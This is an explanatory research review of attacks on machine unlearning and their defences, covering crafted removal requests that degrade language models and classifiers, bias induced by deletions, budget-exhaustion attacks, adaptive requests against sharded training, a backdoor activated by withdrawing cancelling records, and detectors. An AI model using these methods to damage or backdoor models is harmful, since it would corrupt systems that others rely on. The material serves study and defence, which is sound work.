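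The wrong answers were often fluent. One damaged model described death as a 2008 video game and Australia as a science fiction film. The original model refused a request to describe Nintendo as a provider of medical technology, but the damaged one complied.

The requested entities usually didn't seem closely related to the targets. Their names shared little text, although their meanings were moderately similar. An attacker without access to the model's parameters could choose these entities using another model from the same family. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guided the choice, scores for the larger model's targets fell by 0.09 to 0.17. With a 14-billion-parameter guide, the damage was often close to that of the white-box attack. Li and colleagues add that honest requesters could cause the same harm by accident.

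Their remedy, SAUP, compares each request with a list of protected entities before unlearning and flags those whose representations overlap. After unlearning, it retrains the model on the flagged entities while continuing to suppress the requested ones. The difficulty is that restoring one may also restore the other. Let g be the gradient for relearning the protected entity and u the gradient for relearning the requested one. If the two point partly in the same direction, SAUP replaces g with

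g − (g·u / ‖u‖²)u

which removes the shared part. For example, if g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the new gradient is (0, 4). SAUP also trains the model to make the representations of the two entities less alike.

In the worst-affected case, the attack lowered the score for targets from 0.850 to 0.281, and SAUP raised it to 0.781. But SAUP also brought back some of what people had asked the operator to remove. In one test, the score for the requested entities had fallen from 0.830 to 0.294, and SAUP raised it to 0.585, reversing more than half of the removal. SAUP also protects only the entities on the operator's list. Li and colleagues tested one set of requests per attack, so they don't show whether repeated rounds of removal and repair would stay stable.

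### Spreading the damage over many requests

Apart from DDPA, these attacks submit their crafted or carefully chosen data in a single batch. There are good reasons to suspect that an attacker could cause the same harm in many small steps, but this is a conjecture.

With approximate methods, errors can persist from one update to the next. Suppose a model stores the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 10, currently 5, and someone asks 200 times to remove a 10 that was never in the data. Each time, the operator subtracts 10 from the total and reduces the count by one. No request moves the mean by more than 0.008, but together they move it from 5 to 3.75. An attacker who can ruin a classifier with one batch of ten altered images can also make the alterations much weaker, until each update looks normal.

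Li and colleagues' results give some support for gradual harm. Scores for the targets fell by 0.066 after the operator made one pass of unlearning over the requested entities, and by 0.855 after eight passes. In another test, on the Llama model, removing one carefully chosen entity per target lowered the target's score by 0.117, and removing sixteen lowered it by 0.417. If the operator had processed the sixteen separately with the same total effect, each one after the first would have lowered the score by about 0.02 on average. A general test of the model would probably miss such a small change in its knowledge of a single entity.

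However, the attacker may not be able to control how much damage each request does. After one pass, the requested entities' scores had fallen by only 0.033, so an operator who checked whether the removal had worked would run more passes, and each request would then do more damage. Making the requests smaller may not help either, because in *Unlearn and Burn* the white-box attack did almost as much harm to the CIFAR-10 classifier with 10 images as with 100. If an attacker split a request for 100 images into ten smaller ones, the first might therefore be enough to make the model collapse.

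If the operator trains on retained data while unlearning, a slow attack with planted nodes might also do little until most of them had been deleted. The retained data would include the planted nodes that the attacker hadn't yet deleted, so removing 10 of 100 would push the model away from those 10 while pulling it towards the other 90, which the attacker designed to have similar effects. An attacker could design the nodes for gradual removal, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

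A long series also gives the model time to change. The attacker designs each batch for a particular model, and other people's requests, new training data and repairs may make that design less effective. In the example with the mean, suppose each request added about 0.005 to the error and the operator then corrected 1 per cent of the accumulated error. The error would level off at about 0.5 however long the attacker continued. The attacker could design new alterations as the model changed, but could not redesign planted records, because those are fixed once the operator has trained on them.

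## Can removals bias a model against a group or a person?

Removals can make a model worse for one group of people, or wrong about one person, while its overall accuracy hardly changes. This can happen even when the operator retrains perfectly. However, most of the experiments removed data in one batch, and only some involved an attacker.

### How an average hides harm to a group

Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the test cases. A large loss for a small group therefore has little effect on it. In this invented example, the test set has 10,000 cases, and 500 of them belong to a small group:

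| | Share of test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5% | 85% | 75% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall | 100% | 89.75% | 89.25% |

The small group's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If an attacker spread this harm evenly over 50 requests, each request would add one error in the whole test set. If everyone else's accuracy rose by about half a point, overall accuracy wouldn't change.

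De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, found the same pattern in real image classifiers, with no attacker involved. They removed half of one group's training images and retrained the model without them.

| Dataset and group | Group's accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 40.6% → 34.4% | 95.9% → 95.9% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 56.6% → 49.4% | 87.7% → 86.5% |
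| FairFace, African Americans aged 20 to 29 | 71.2% → 58.7% | 57.2% → 56.5% |

Blond men made up about 0.8 per cent of the CelebA training data, so removing half of them took away only 0.4 per cent of it. If they are equally rare in the test data, the 6.2-point drop in accuracy for this group lowers overall accuracy by about 0.05 points.

Large groups were much less vulnerable. When De Min and colleagues removed 90 per cent of both the blond men and the non-blond women, accuracy fell by about 20 points on the men but only slightly on the women, although the women's share of the data had dropped from 44 to 7 per cent.

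Much of the harm came from the changed balance of the training data. When the researchers retrained again and used the group's remaining images more often to make up for the missing ones, accuracy recovered to 41.3 per cent for the CelebA group and 69.6 per cent for the FairFace group. It recovered to only 51.6 per cent on Waterbirds, where so few of the group's images remained that the model probably overfitted to them.

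### Two measures of fairness

Researchers usually measure this kind of bias by comparing a model's predictions for two groups, a and b. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model makes a particular prediction, such as "will repay the loan", and let Y be the true outcome.

Demographic parity requires the model to make that prediction equally often for both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group b)

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome. For both y = 0 and y = 1, it requires

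P(Ŷ = 1 | group a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group b, Y = y)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides of the first equation. A common version of the equalized odds gap averages the differences for y = 0 and y = 1.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group, and 60 from group a and 40 from group b would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its parity gap is 20 points and its equalized odds gap is zero. Suppose that, after a series of removals, the model rejects 10 of the 40 applicants in group b who would repay and approves 10 of the 60 who would not. It still approves 40 per cent of the group, so the parity gap is still 20 points. But the equalized odds gap has risen to about 21 points, the average of the 25-point gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay and the 16.7-point gap among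 those who would not.

### Removals that come mostly from one group

Zhao and colleagues introduce their attacks with a small example of this problem. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, in which white defendants are the minority. When the researchers removed up to half of the white defendants' records at random, both fairness gaps widened.

This suggests that an attacker may not need to choose individual records carefully if they know which group to target. But the evidence is one illustration on one dataset, and we can't tell from a wider gap which group's results got worse. The chart's scale runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.35, so the model was probably quite unfair before any removals and the change was fairly modest.

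Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, found a much smaller effect in a similar test. They removed half of either the privileged or the unprivileged group from COMPAS and two other datasets, then retrained a small neural network. Fairness changed only slightly, so the larger COMPAS effect may depend on the model or the exact measure.

*Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) reports that, in tests on a German credit dataset, removing people from the unprivileged group added more bias than removing the same share of the privileged group.

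The clearest evidence that removals can create bias comes from a larger experiment with models that process images and text. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) invented 4,000 people with generated faces and balanced personal profiles. They trained a model on half of them, removed half of the right-wing men, and tested whether the model's predictions about the politics of unfamiliar people depended on gender.

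After perfect retraining, the parity gap rose from 4.3 to 30.4 points. Accuracy on the retained data barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.6 per cent. Removing half of the adults with low net worth instead raised the gap from 4.4 to 17.7 points and lowered accuracy on the retained data by 1 point. A second model also became more biased in both tests.

Removals can bias a model even when all the remaining records are accurate. Suppose the training data contain 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is right-wing. If 25 right-wing men have their records removed, 25 of the remaining 75 men are right-wing, or 33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the women. A model that learns these proportions has a parity gap of 17 points.

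Most of the approximate methods that Orsingher and colleagues tested on the first model produced less bias than retraining, but they usually also removed less. For example, training on random labels to remove right-wing men left a parity gap of only 2.5 points, but the model still answered 40 per cent of questions about the removed people correctly, compared with 17 per cent after retraining. So an operator who removes data more thoroughly may end up with a more biased model.

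The approximate methods also damaged the model in other ways. On the reasoning part of a general test of questions about images, the original model scored 672, and the four unlearned versions tested scored between 246 and 486. An operator who ran this test would have noticed a problem, though not necessarily the bias.

Removing a group's label rather than its training records can also cause bias. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) suppressed the label "young woman" in an image classifier, and the classifier's predictions shifted mainly to "old woman".

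### Deletions chosen to cause bias

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, tested an attacker who deliberately widens a fairness gap. The attacker poses as an ordinary data provider and looks for genuine student records whose removal maximises

L_fair − λ·L_train

L_fair measures how differently the model scores students from different groups who had the same outcome. L_train is the model's ordinary training loss, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping it low. The attacker therefore tries to increase bias without making the model noticeably less accurate. The search for records is much like the one in Zhao and colleagues' one-batch attack.

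The largest effect was on a logistic regression model that predicted final grades in a dataset of 649 students. The equalized odds gap between male and female students grew by about 210%, which would take it from roughly 0.04 to 0.11. Random removals increased the gap by less than 10%, even when all the removed students belonged to one group. In the COMPAS example, by contrast, random removals from one group were enough to widen the gap.

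The attack also worked against SISA, so losing the chosen records can probably cause the bias by itself. Requests designed against one unlearning method could also succeed against another, so the attacker may not need to know which method the operator uses.

Qian and colleagues argue that the attack preserves accuracy and is therefore hard to notice, but their results only partly support this. They tested three kinds of model on each of three datasets:

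| Dataset | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Larger neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | 74.9% → 78.0% | 84.6% → 78.7% | 84.7% → 80.3% |
| Student Performance | 91.5% → 90.1% | 92.5% → 91.1% | 91.0% → 91.3% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | 82.6% → 76.0% | 84.6% → 80.8% | 82.3% → 81.1% |

Accuracy fell by at least 3.7 points in four of the nine cases, a drop that a routine test might well detect. The attack was better hidden on Student Performance, where accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. An attacker could perhaps spread a larger drop over many requests, but the study tested only single batches.

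### Changing the outcome for one person

Harm to one person is even harder to see, because one more wrong prediction barely changes a group's results. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies such harm in federated learning. In its main example, several banks jointly train a credit-rating model, and one of them wants it to give a rival bank's customer a low rating.

The attacking bank first finds which of its own records most help the model classify the customer correctly. It does this with an influence function:

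influence of record z = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a record and H is the Hessian. A large negative value means that giving z more weight would reduce the model's error on the target. The attacker keeps a set of these influential records that share a label.

Deleting these records entirely would do little, according to Chen and colleagues, partly because the other banks' data also affect the prediction. The attacker instead asks to unlearn part of each record, chosen so that what remains closely resembles the target customer but carries a different label. The attacker then updates its copy of the model with these altered records and sends the result to the central server. This crafted request works much like data poisoning disguised as a removal.

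The attacker must know the target's data and be able to alter its own records, but doesn't need the other banks' data. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but in their account of federated learning, every participant downloads the shared model, so a malicious participant would normally have a copy.

In the main tests, two malicious participants joined a group of 10 or 20, and their malicious requests amounted to 0.3 per cent. The paper defines its limit on requests as a share of the attacker's own records. The headline success rate is 80 per cent, but the rate varied a lot with the data. The table shows how often the model misclassified the chosen targets.

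| Dataset | Participants have similar data | Participants have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 91% | 70% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 84% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures of objects) | 93% | 84% |

Ordinary unlearning caused the same mistakes less than 8 per cent of the time, and average overall accuracy changed by less than 1 point. On real credit data, the attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The credit model was only about 56 per cent accurate before the attack, so this result is weak evidence about how a good credit model would respond.

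The attack also becomes less effective in larger groups. Two attackers had a high success rate among 20 participants but a much lower one among 60. Attacking nine people at once instead of one reduced success by about 45 per cent.

Chen and colleagues propose a defence based on the size of each participant's update. Malicious updates were usually larger than honest ones in the early rounds, so the server flags any update whose size is above the upper quartile and multiplies it by a fraction such as 0.1. This lowered the success rate to 35 per cent on Purchase, 15 per cent on MNIST and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. But about a quarter of updates are always above the upper quartile, so the server would sometimes weaken honest updates too.

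An attacker might avoid this defence by making smaller changes. With changes at 60 per cent of full strength, one version of the attack still succeeded 65 per cent of the time on Purchase and MNIST and 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the defence would catch these weaker changes. They expect a continuous attack on a changing system to become less effective, because the influential records may be deleted or lose their influence.

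### Deliberate and accidental bias

The education study and *FedMUA* show that attackers can deliberately bias a model, at least in small experiments. The other removal experiments show what might happen by accident if one group asked for erasure more often than others. They simulate this imbalance, so they don't show how common it is.

Some indirect evidence suggests that real requests would be unbalanced. Orsingher and colleagues cite research in which the value people placed on their privacy varied with their income, education and where they lived. De Min and colleagues cite a finding that 44.4 per cent of erasure requests to news websites concerned crimes or professional wrongdoing. If the same people asked to have their data removed from a fraud detector's training set, the detector could lose many of its examples of fraud.

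The evidence about trained models is weaker than it may appear. Zhang and colleagues took from earlier research the idea that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to request removal, and used it to design their simulation. They didn't measure who makes requests, although De Min and colleagues credit them with finding this pattern.

Bias against a group can arise more easily by accident than through a deliberate attack. People who care about privacy can make a model worse for others in their group by withdrawing their own data. An outsider who wanted the same effect would have to control many of the group's accounts or persuade its members to request removals together. Testing accuracy separately for each group could reveal the harm, but not whether it was deliberate.

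## Do formal guarantees hold over a long series of requests?

Some formal guarantees do hold over a long series of requests, but most concern whether the deleted data is forgotten. Only a few theorems limit how much usefulness the model loses. Many of the proofs require a convex loss function, and many assume that nobody looks at earlier models before choosing what to delete, an assumption an attacker can violate.

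### Error budgets

In the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues, the random noise can hide only a limited amount of the gradient that the Newton steps leave behind, so the operator has an error budget:

budget = σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the values in several of their tests, the budget is about 0.23σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

For each removal, the operator calculates an upper limit on the new leftover gradient and adds it to a running total. If the total would exceed the budget, the operator retrains from scratch with fresh noise and resets the total to zero. With a hypothetical budget of 1.0, the operator can process 500 removals before retraining if each adds 0.002 to the total, but only 50 if each adds 0.02.

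Guo and colleagues prove that the error bounds for individual removals can be added together. Suppose each removal leaves a gradient of at most e. After the first removal, the parameters are no longer the exact optimum for the retained data, but they are the exact optimum for a slightly adjusted loss that cancels the leftover gradient. The next removal therefore also starts from an exact optimum and adds at most another e, so the total after T removals is at most T·e.

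Some people's data use up the budget faster than others'. When Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by how much removing them would change the model, oddly shaped digits ranked highest and typical ones lowest. Processing requests together doesn't necessarily help. The worst-case budget use from removing m records in one step grows with m², because the operator calculates the loss's curvature only once for the whole batch.

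A bigger budget also lowers accuracy from the start. In a test with no attacker, an ordinary model was 88.6 per cent accurate on LSUN, a dataset of pictures of scenes, compared with 83.3 per cent for one that could handle over 10,000 removals before retraining.

The budget stops approximation errors from building up indefinitely. In these models, the loss has a curvature of at least λn in every direction, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters and n is the number of retained records. The distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters is therefore at most the running total divided by λn. But the total doesn't include accuracy lost from removing useful data, so the strongest possible requesters could damage the model without exceeding the budget.

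### Using up the budget on purpose

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, tested an attacker who tries to exhaust this budget. The attacker controls several users and slightly alters their data before the operator trains the model, so that the records will take more computation to remove. The attacker then requests the removal of these records one at a time. The table shows how many requests a logistic regression model could handle, on average, before it had to be retrained.

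| Dataset | Unaltered data | Altered data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| MNIST (3s and 8s only) | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Human activity (phone sensors) | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

On the 3s and 8s, the average altered record used about 16 times as much of the budget as an unaltered one. With less noise and a weaker penalty, every altered record triggered retraining immediately, although that model could handle only about six ordinary removals.

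Even when the attacker could alter an image by at most 0.5 per cent of the maximum possible change, the number of removals before retraining fell from 131 to 72. At 5 per cent it fell to 8. An attacker who couldn't see the model or other people's data did about as well by designing the changes using similar data. Over a series of 500 requests, the attack became moderately more effective, probably because the model came to resemble the one the attacker had planned for.

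This is direct evidence that an attacker can exploit a long series of requests, but the harm is a higher computing bill for the operator. The altered data changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.6 points before any removals, and Marchant and colleagues don't report accuracy afterwards. The attack could threaten accuracy if the operator responded by retraining less often. Marchant and colleagues suggest that methods with a fixed running time would resist the slowdown, but the same requests might then leave data incompletely erased or the model in an unpredictable state.

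### How many deletions a model can take

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, address accuracy directly. Their measure, deletion capacity, is the largest number of records that a method can unlearn before the model's expected error on new data exceeds a set limit. In symbols, it is the largest m for which

E[max F(model after removing S)] − F* ≤ limit

where the maximum is over every set S of at most m training records, F is the expected loss on new data, and F* is the lowest loss any model of that kind could achieve. Because the definition uses the most damaging set of deletions, it covers the harm from losing useful data as well as the harm from the unlearning method.

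Sekhari and colleagues compare their method with differential privacy, which has a formal definition much like that of certified unlearning. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and every set O of possible outputs,

P(M(X) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ O) + δ

Differentially private training needs no unlearning step, but its protection weakens as more people ask to have their data removed. With δ = 0, if the privacy limit for one record is ε, the limit for ten records together is 10ε.

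For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues' method can unlearn on the order of n/d^(1/4) records, where n is the size of the training set and d is the number of parameters. Differential privacy alone guarantees only about n/d^(1/2). With a million records and 10,000 parameters, these expressions give 100,000 and 10,000. Both expressions leave out constants that affect the real capacities, so the comparison is more informative than either number. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for methods based on differential privacy.

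This theory covers one batch of deletions, and its guarantee doesn't automatically apply when the same records are deleted one at a time. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) instead allows any sequence of additions and deletions. Its strongest standard requires a limit on error that doesn't grow with the number of requests. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that the standard also requires the time per update to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of requests, which only doubles between a thousand requests and a million.

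### When requests depend on earlier models

Exact unlearning methods can also lose their guarantee when people choose requests after seeing the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows this for SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data.

Suppose the training data contain two copies of every record, and the operator divides them at random among three shards. Each shard's model labels its own records correctly and gives no useful answer for any others. The system decides by majority vote, so it gets a record right only if the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. An attacker then requests the removal of every record that the system gets right. Both copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so only one model out of three labels it correctly, and the system gets all the remaining records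 wrong. Retraining from scratch would shuffle these records among the shards again, and the system would get about two-thirds of them right.

The attacker in this example needs only the training records and the system's answers to them, and could file the requests one at a time. Accuracy on the remaining records would gradually fall from about 67 per cent to zero. If the attacker had fixed the list without seeing any answers, SISA's guarantee would have held perfectly. It fails because SISA keeps using the original random division, and the system's answers reveal what that division was. (Cianfarani and Cohen's proof that watching the model gives a fully informed requester no advantage assumes that the operator retrains afresh.)

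The example is extreme, since the attacker deletes two-thirds of the data. Gupta and colleagues also tested real image classifiers with two or six shards, whose individual models the attacker could see. The attacker guessed which shard held each picture by finding the model most confident about it, then deleted the pictures that seemed to belong to half of the shards. Under full retraining, those shards' models would be equally likely to be more or less accurate than the others. SISA's results differed from this on all three datasets. The test measured only whether someone could distinguish SISA from retraining, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an attacker could destroy.

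The operator can restore the guarantee by using differential privacy to protect the random division into shards. The operator adds noise to the vote so that each answer reveals very little about which shard holds which record. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for requests fixed in advance then extends to adaptive ones, with somewhat weaker parameters.

The cost depends on how many questions people ask the model. Each answer reveals a little more about the division, so the operator must retrain completely after about

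ε² / (8ε′² ln(1/δ))

answers, where ε′ is the privacy loss per answer and ε is the total allowed. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, an ε′ of 0.01 allows 22 answers between retrainings. Reducing ε′ to 0.001 allows 2,261, but makes each answer noisier. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, though, adding a modest amount of noise during training was enough to defeat the attack, with only a modest loss of accuracy.

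They believe several existing methods, including Guo and colleagues' certified removal, already withstand adaptive requests because these methods are either deterministic or draw their random numbers after the request arrives. That reason doesn't clearly apply to certified removal, which draws its noise once, during training, and keeps it until the next retraining.

Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that even full retraining can reveal deleted data if deletion requests depend on earlier models. In their example, the model is the sum of its records. The data are either −2, −1, 2 or −2, 1, 2, so the sum is either −1 or 1. Suppose people with negative records leave if the sum is negative, and people with positive records leave otherwise. In the first case only the 2 remains, and in the second only the −2. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the final model,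 can work out whether the deleted middle record was −1 or 1, because that record influenced who else left even though retraining removed it completely.

They also warn about methods that store partial calculations to speed up later removals. These hidden records can retain traces of deleted data and leak them across many later models, even if each model separately meets its guarantee. This concern applies to Gupta and colleagues' own remedy.

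Chourasia and Shah therefore require the operator to keep no such hidden records and to protect the remaining people's data with differential privacy. They prove that differential privacy, combined with a deletion guarantee for requests fixed in advance, is enough to cover adaptive requests. However, it can greatly reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues with ε of about 0.1, a fully private classifier of house numbers was 22.7 per cent accurate. A system that used a private network to extract features, and certified removal for its final layer, reached 71.2 per cent.

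### A limit that doesn't grow with the number of requests

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, from October 2026, changes the reference model used for long series of requests. Most earlier work compares the current model with one retrained without any of the data deleted so far. The two training sets differ more after every request, so the operator has to keep adding more noise or doing more computation.

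The new method, Counterfactual Sequential Unlearning (CoSU), considers one request at a time. For the hundredth request, the reference is the model the operator would have if the hundredth person's data had never been in the training set and the previous 99 removals had still happened as they did. Each person gets a separate certificate, which remains valid after later removals. But the certificates don't combine into a guarantee that the model resembles one retrained without any of the removed data.

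Let K be the fixed number of noisy training steps that CoSU takes after each request, with noise in proportion to the number of records removed. Let Eᵣ be the expected difference, after request r, between the model's loss on the retained data and the lowest loss possible. If no request exceeds g records, then

Eᵣ ≤ c^(Kr)·E₀ + [Bc^(2K) / (1 − c^K)] · [g² / (1 − c^K) + ph²]

Here c is the fraction, below 1, of the old error that remains after each training step, p is the number of parameters, h is g divided by a number that shrinks as the privacy requirement gets stricter, and B depends on the shape of the loss. The limit levels off because the first term disappears over time and the second doesn't contain r. In the paper's main tests, c was 50/51, so the old error in the bound is multiplied by 0.91 after five steps and by 0.36 after 51.

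The theorem compares the model's loss with that of the best possible fit to the remaining data, so it limits the harm from the unlearning method but not the harm from losing useful records. The limit is also conservative, and in one test it was about 80 times the actual excess loss.

The main experiment used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on 279,306 digits by 2,480 writers, then removed 100 randomly chosen writers one after another, with no attacker involved. Before any removals, the model without privacy noise was 88.4 per cent accurate. The table shows accuracy, with ε = 0.5 for the private methods.

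| Method | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy | Training steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSU, 5 steps | 81.0% | 77.4% | 5 |
| CoSU, 15 steps | 83.6% | 80.3% | 15 |
| CoSU, 31 steps | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31 |
| CoSU, 51 steps | 87.4% | 86.6% | 51 |
| Differential privacy, set for the largest writer | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 records per writer | 79.6% | 79.6% | 0 |

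Exact retraining took 200 steps per request and ended at 88.3 per cent, so CoSU could come within a percentage point of it using about a quarter of the computation. CoSU's advantage over differential privacy depended on how strict the guarantee was. At ε = 1, the best differentially private model reached 87.5 per cent and CoSU reached 88.1 per cent.

In a separate test with 50 requests to remove one record each, CoSU needed 5 steps per request and Descent-to-Delete about 340. A third method, Langevin Unlearning, needed 474 more steps with each new request and soon took longer than retraining. All three kept their accuracy at about 88.5 per cent. The two older methods use more computation but provide a different guarantee from CoSU's, because they certify against a model retrained without all the deleted data.

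### Requests that depend on one another

CoSU's certificates assume that requests are independent of the released models and of one another. An adaptive requester breaks the first assumption, and a group of people who leave together breaks the second.

The researchers tested the second by splitting one person's data across several requests and certifying each request as if it came from a different person. The data were 16 copies of one mislabelled image, chosen to be close to the worst case. An attacker then tried to tell from the final model whether those images had ever been in the training set. The certificate limited the attacker's success to 0.30, on a scale where zero means the two cases look identical.

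| Number of requests | Attacker's measured success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.91 |

Each request had a valid certificate by its own standard, but together the requests exceeded the limit threefold. For an ordinary writer with 101 images, success never rose above 0.14, so most people would have been safe.

The remedy is to combine related requests into one, or to certify them jointly if they arrive at different times. If all the requests in a long series are related and equally large, joint certification eventually requires about 1.6 times as much noise with 51 steps per request, and about 10.6 times as much with 5 steps. The operator must also know which requests are related, and people carrying out a slow attack would have a strong reason to hide this.

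The limit on lost performance looks more robust than the privacy certificates. Its proof relies on the size of each request and the fresh noise added afterwards, and doesn't appear to assume that requests are independent. If it doesn't, a coordinated or adaptive attacker could invalidate the privacy certificates without pushing the model's excess loss past the limit.

But doubling the size of the largest request quadruples the limit. When the researchers simulated organisations whose members left together, with up to 390 records per request, a large departure temporarily reduced accuracy to about 75 per cent with 51 steps and 50 per cent with 15. The drop came from the noise that the operator had to add to certify such a large removal, not from the missing data, since 390 records are only 0.14 per cent of the training set. Accuracy recovered as smaller requests followed, but an attacker who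 kept sending large ones might be able to keep accuracy low.

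## How can a slow decline be detected?

An operator can look for a slow attack in the individual requests, in their pattern over time, and in the model's performance. Published tests mostly cover individual requests, where a slow attack is hardest to see. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline and adding up the small losses should reveal a gradual fall in accuracy much sooner than comparing each version with the last. The main attack studies don't test this, so the support for it is statistical rather than experimental. Some attacks also leave accuracy unchanged, so this method would miss them.

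### Checking each request

The operator can reject any request whose data don't match a stored training record. Requiring an exact match would reject honest people whose photos had been compressed, so *Unlearn and Burn* tried six filters that allow small differences. Four compared image hashes, which are similar for similar pictures, one used a neural network's measure of visual similarity, and one compared pixels directly. The tests used 100 CIFAR-10 images, which the attacker altered before requesting their removal and the honest requester only resaved as JPEG files.

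The paper measures each filter by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen malicious request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

When the attacker could change the images freely, most AUROC scores were above 0.7. When the changes were kept small, the scores often dropped well below 0.5, because the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were. The neural network's measure was highly effective against the large changes but the weakest of the six against the small ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, since it would flag honest people who send nearly perfect copies, and an attacker could get past it by making slightly larger changes.

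No kind of matching can catch planted or genuine records, because both really were in the training set.

An operator without the training data could use membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training set. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the usual method, which is to train several "shadow" models on similar data, then train a classifier on their outputs to distinguish records they have seen from records they haven't. Hu and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation, is often inaccurate, and works poorly on models that generalise well. Even a perfect test would miss the same cases as matching.

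Hu and colleagues also doubt that general anomaly detection would help, because a company hosting someone else's model has no similar data from which to learn what a normal request looks like. The company could check that the label submitted with each image matches the model's prediction, but one version of their attack passes this check by keeping each image just on the correct side of the boundary between two labels.

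A different approach is to measure how a record would change the model. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a defence by Qian, Zhao and others that compares each record's gradient with those of other records in its class and drops the ones that differ too much. One way to compare two gradients is by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g · ḡ) / (‖g‖‖ḡ‖)

g is the record's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient for its class. If ḡ is (4, 3), a record with gradient (3, 4) scores 0.96, while one with gradient (−3, 4) scores 0 and would look suspicious. The score could detect some planted data, but an honest person with unusual data might also score low, and an attacker who withdraws typical records would score high.

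### Tests on planted records

In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested two detectors against an attacker who plants harmful records alongside correctly labelled records that cancel their effect, then later withdraws the correctly labelled ones. The withdrawal activates a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular trigger.

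The first detector measures the model's uncertainty about a submitted record with the formula

impurity = 1 − Σ p²

where the sum covers the probabilities p that the model gives to each label. If one label has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the impurity is about 0.02. If two labels have 0.5 each, it is 0.5. The harmful and cancelling records teach the model contradictory lessons, so the model should be less certain about them than about ordinary training data.

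Before any removals, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.84 across four image datasets when the trigger was a visible pattern. The average fell to 0.70 when the operator used SISA with five shards. Each shard's model had fewer records to learn, so it could fit the cancelling records more confidently.

The second detector uses SISA's separate models. For each submitted record, it calculates the standard deviation of the probabilities that the models give to the correct label. If five models give an ordinary picture probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.91, the standard deviation is about 0.02. If only one model has trained on a planted picture, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.27.

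Before any removals, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.812 across 16 settings (the four datasets, each with three, five, seven or nine shards). This means it ranked a randomly chosen cancelling record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 81 per cent of the time. With five shards the average was 0.82, well above the first detector's 0.70, but with nine shards it was only 0.77. Once the attacker had removed 80 per cent of the cancelling records, the average over all 16 settings rose to 0.88, so detection was easier late in the attack.

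A detector with an AUROC of 0.812 would still produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. If the scores of honest and malicious requests followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 20 per cent of honest requests would detect about 66 per cent of malicious ones. In a batch of 1,000 requests with 10 malicious ones, the operator would flag about 198 honest requests and six or seven malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues' tests used equal numbers of clean and cancelling records, so they don't show this problem.

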